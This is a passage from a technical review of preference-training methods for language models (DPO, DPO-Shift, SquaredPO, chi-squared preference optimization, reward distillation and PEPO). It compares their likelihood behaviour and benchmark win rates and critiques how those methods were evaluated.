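| Before preference training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.7 | 6.50 | 6.58 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

The chosen responses are most likely at the smallest f, where both models do clearly worse than with plain DPO. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that chat quality peaks at a moderate likelihood. The gains at larger values of f are small and irregular. Including runs that changed f during training, 7 of 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen. The best setting was 0.23 points above DPO for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen, but the best of 16 noisy scores will usually look good even if nothing has improved.

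The run with f = 0.95 is more informative. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity (e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token) on the chosen responses of the test set. It was 19.0 after DPO and 4.5 after DPO-Shift, so the typical probability of a token in a chosen response was about 0.05 and 0.22 respectively. This difference multiplies over a whole response. Although DPO-Shift prevented most of the fall in likelihood, its MT-Bench scores at this setting were slightly below DPO's for Llama and equal to DPO's for Qwen.

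Yang and colleagues also had a Llama 3.3 70B model compare the answers directly, and DPO-Shift won consistently when f was close to 1. But they gave the judge an answer from the dataset as a reference and told it to decide, among other things, which response was closer in meaning to that answer. This favors a method that keeps a model near the dataset's answers. Length may also matter, since they noticed that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful, although they told the judge to ignore length.

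### SquaredPO and the amount of training

Pipano and colleagues derived SquaredPO from their analysis of why DPO allows the chosen likelihood to fall. In that analysis, the penalty behind DPO is lowest when a response has 37% of its reference probability, so the best solutions can push chosen responses down to that level or below. The level is 57% for χ²-preference optimization and 100% for SquaredPO. Their analysis therefore no longer implies that the chosen likelihood must fall under SquaredPO, though it doesn't rule this out.

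In a four-epoch experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, SquaredPO made the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses much smaller but did not stop it. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 4.2% kept becoming less likely in every later epoch under SquaredPO, compared with 99.6% under DPO.

Pipano and colleagues explain this by an effective β that rises when the chosen response loses probability, which strengthens the regularization. The effective β also rises when the rejected response loses probability. For the loss to imply a 95% chance that the chosen response wins, DPO at β = 0.01 needs a margin of about 294 log-units, while SquaredPO gets there if the rejected response alone falls by about 4.2 log-units. The SquaredPO loss is therefore nearly satisfied after a far smaller change to the model, and further training has little effect.

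DPO and SquaredPO have different regularization strengths at the same β. SquaredPO may protect the chosen responses because it acts specifically on their likelihood, or because it stops training early. Running DPO with a larger β would help distinguish these explanations.

### χ²-preference optimization

Huang and colleagues address overoptimization more directly by replacing the KL penalty with a mixture of KL and χ² divergence. Apart from constants, the χ² part is the average of p/p₀ over responses sampled from p. They prove that it limits how much a reward error on the data can grow when the model's responses change.

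In an example from Song and colleagues, training raises the probability of an overrated response from one in 10,000 to 69%. The KL divergence is only about 5.7, but the average of p/p₀ is about 4,800, so the choice of penalty matters. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under KL can make a response up to about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as before. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about 11 times.

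In the four-response example at the start of this section, the method gives A a probability of about 72% and C 26%, even though it uses the same wrong reward for C. Pessimism keeps the response in the data from becoming less likely, without any imitation loss. The theorem assumes that the reference model generated the data, but it does not require a convex class of models, as the guarantee of Liu and colleagues for the trainable loss does.

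The earlier table shows that the method also favors the chosen response, to a limited extent. If u is positive and v is negative, the upward push is stronger than the downward push. But if both responses have already become much less likely, eᵘ and eᵛ are close to zero and the pushes are nearly the same as in DPO. The method therefore protects no better than DPO against a fall that shared parameters have already caused.

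Huang and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR and had GPT-4o compare the summaries with a baseline. Pipano and colleagues later included the method in an experiment where GPT-4 compared summaries with those of the untrained Llama model. The table gives win rates in percent. The experiments used different baselines, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Model and β | Epochs | DPO | χ²-preference optimization | SquaredPO |
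|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, β = 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 | 56.5 | not tested |
| | 2 | 50.3 | 56.1 | not tested |
| | 4 | 38.0 | 48.0 | not tested |
| Pythia 1B, β = 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 | 50.6 | not tested |
| | 2 | 3.4 | 52.8 | not tested |
| | 4 | 0.5 | 51.6 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, β = 0.01 | 1 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 50.8 |
| | 2 | 45.0 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| | 4 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 51.0 |

Both alternatives are far more robust than DPO when training is long or β is small, but the advantage disappears when each method uses its best setting. With Pythia, χ²-preference optimization reached 56.5% and DPO reached 55.8%. With Llama, SquaredPO reached 51.0% and DPO reached 51.8%. These differences are within the standard errors, which range from 0.7 to 2.1 points.

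The Llama results are also weak evidence that any method improved the model, because an unchanged model would win about 50% of the time. SquaredPO stayed at about 51% for four epochs, so it avoided damage without making the summaries much better. Pipano and colleagues used β = 0.01 and other standard DPO settings and did not tune SquaredPO, so it might do better with other settings. DPO might too, because its best β may be higher when training lasts four epochs.

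After four epochs of Llama training, SquaredPO performs best, followed by χ²-preference optimization and then DPO. Pipano and colleagues' theory of likelihood predicts this order. But a theory of overoptimization would also favor the two alternatives over DPO, as would the idea that smaller changes to a model do less damage, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither experiment included DPO with an NLL term, so we can't tell from them whether the term would have given the same robustness, or whether it would also have improved the summaries at the best setting, as imitating good answers might.

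### Fitting the reward more carefully

Reward distillation, the method of Fisch and colleagues, separates learning the reward from learning the policy. It first fits a reward model r, then trains the policy so that its implicit reward differences match those of r. For two responses y₁ and y₂, the loss is

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · [log(p(y₁ | x) / p₀(y₁ | x)) − log(p(y₂ | x) / p₀(y₂ | x))])²

Unlike the DPO loss, the reward distillation loss has a finite target. The loss is zero when the implicit reward difference equals the target, and it increases if the margin grows further. Training can also use response pairs that no human has compared. The pessimistic version uses several reward models, and a policy only has to match one of them.

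Distillation's advantage over plain DPO on TL;DR data that favored short summaries may partly reflect the scoring model's bias towards longer ones, which would raise the scores of any method that resists the data's preference for short summaries. The comparison with pessimistic DPO is also weak evidence about the usual NLL term, which trains the model to imitate the preferred responses instead of the reference model.

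### A direct comparison with the NLL term

Among these alternatives, the only one whose published experiments include a direct test against DPO plus a log-likelihood term on general chat is PEPO, or Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* introduced it in 2026. The data are split into L equal parts, and training fits a separate small adapter to each part, all on the same frozen model. The loss is DPO's with a constant λ added inside the sigmoid:

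−log σ(β · margin + λ)

When the model writes, it combines the adapters by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives each possible next token, then rescaling the results to sum to one. Suppose two adapters give three tokens probabilities of (0.70, 0.10, 0.20) and (0.60, 0.35, 0.05). The lowest values are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.05, which become 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The second and third tokens, which only one adapter favors, end up with less probability than that adapter gave them.

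PEPO is pessimistic but has no imitation term, and it mainly corrects one kind of error. If sampling error makes one adapter overrate a response, the others probably won't, and taking the minimum removes most of the error. But all the adapters start from the same model. If that model's geometry moves probability from No to Yes whenever training prefers No to Never, every adapter will have the same error, and the minimum will keep it. An improvement from PEPO therefore suggests sampling error more than the displacement in the one-token experiments.

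The models were trained on UltraFeedback, with β = 0.1 for both DPO and PEPO. Llama 3 70B judged their answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts against the starting model's answers. Plain DPO improved for the first few epochs and then got much worse, while PEPO leveled off when L was large enough. The table shows the win rates of PEPO and the two other pessimistic methods, each at its best epoch.

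| Model | PEPO | χ²-preference optimization | DPO + log-likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is too large to be explained by chance in which prompts were chosen. On Mistral, DPO with the log-likelihood term also did about 10 points worse than χ²-preference optimization. At face value, these results favor explicit pessimism over the log-likelihood term.

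But the log-likelihood term in this experiment is not the one in the usual recipes. It imitates both the chosen and the rejected responses, as an estimate of the distribution that produced the data. If the two have equal weight a, the update for one pair is

(w + a) · ∇log p(y⁺ | x) − (w − a) · ∇log p(y⁻ | x)

The log-likelihood term also raises the probability of the rejected response, so once DPO's weight w falls below the term's weight a, training raises the probability of both responses. A term that imitated only the preferred response would not do this. The term's coefficient was 0.005. If the term sums over tokens, a equals w at a margin of about 29, so the term can matter. If it averages over a 200-token response, a starts out 2,000 times smaller than w, and the method is almost plain DPO.

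The paper describes tests of several values of L and λ for PEPO, but gives only one coefficient for the log-likelihood term. All runs used one random seed, and choosing the best epoch by win rate on the test prompts favors methods whose scores vary a lot between epochs. When PEPO uses three adapters, each takes only a third as many steps per epoch as a DPO model, which may delay the decline in later epochs. The win rates may also reward longer answers, a known problem with AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores.

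The theory gives limited help in interpreting the results. It covers finite tables of prompts and responses, and it requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of possible responses. It also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ) adapters, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses and δ is the accepted probability of failure. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is more than 8,000 adapters even for a single prompt, while the researchers used between two and four.

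One objection is that the guarantees for χ²-preference optimization and the log-likelihood term don't hold on UltraFeedback, because other models wrote the responses and the distribution of those responses is unknown. The objection is stronger against χ²-preference optimization, because its penalty is defined as if the reference model had written the responses. The log-likelihood term needs only samples from its baseline policy, which the dataset contains.

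Their small experiment with three responses shows the difference. The data source gives the best response 93% of the time, while the reference model gives it only 0.025% of the time. Plain DPO fails to find the best response, as does χ²-preference optimization, which treats it as poorly covered. PEPO finds it with enough data. A term that imitates winners should also pull the model towards the best response, which makes up at least 93% of the winners. The term would help here because the winners are good, and it would also be pessimistic about the two responses that the data rarely contain.
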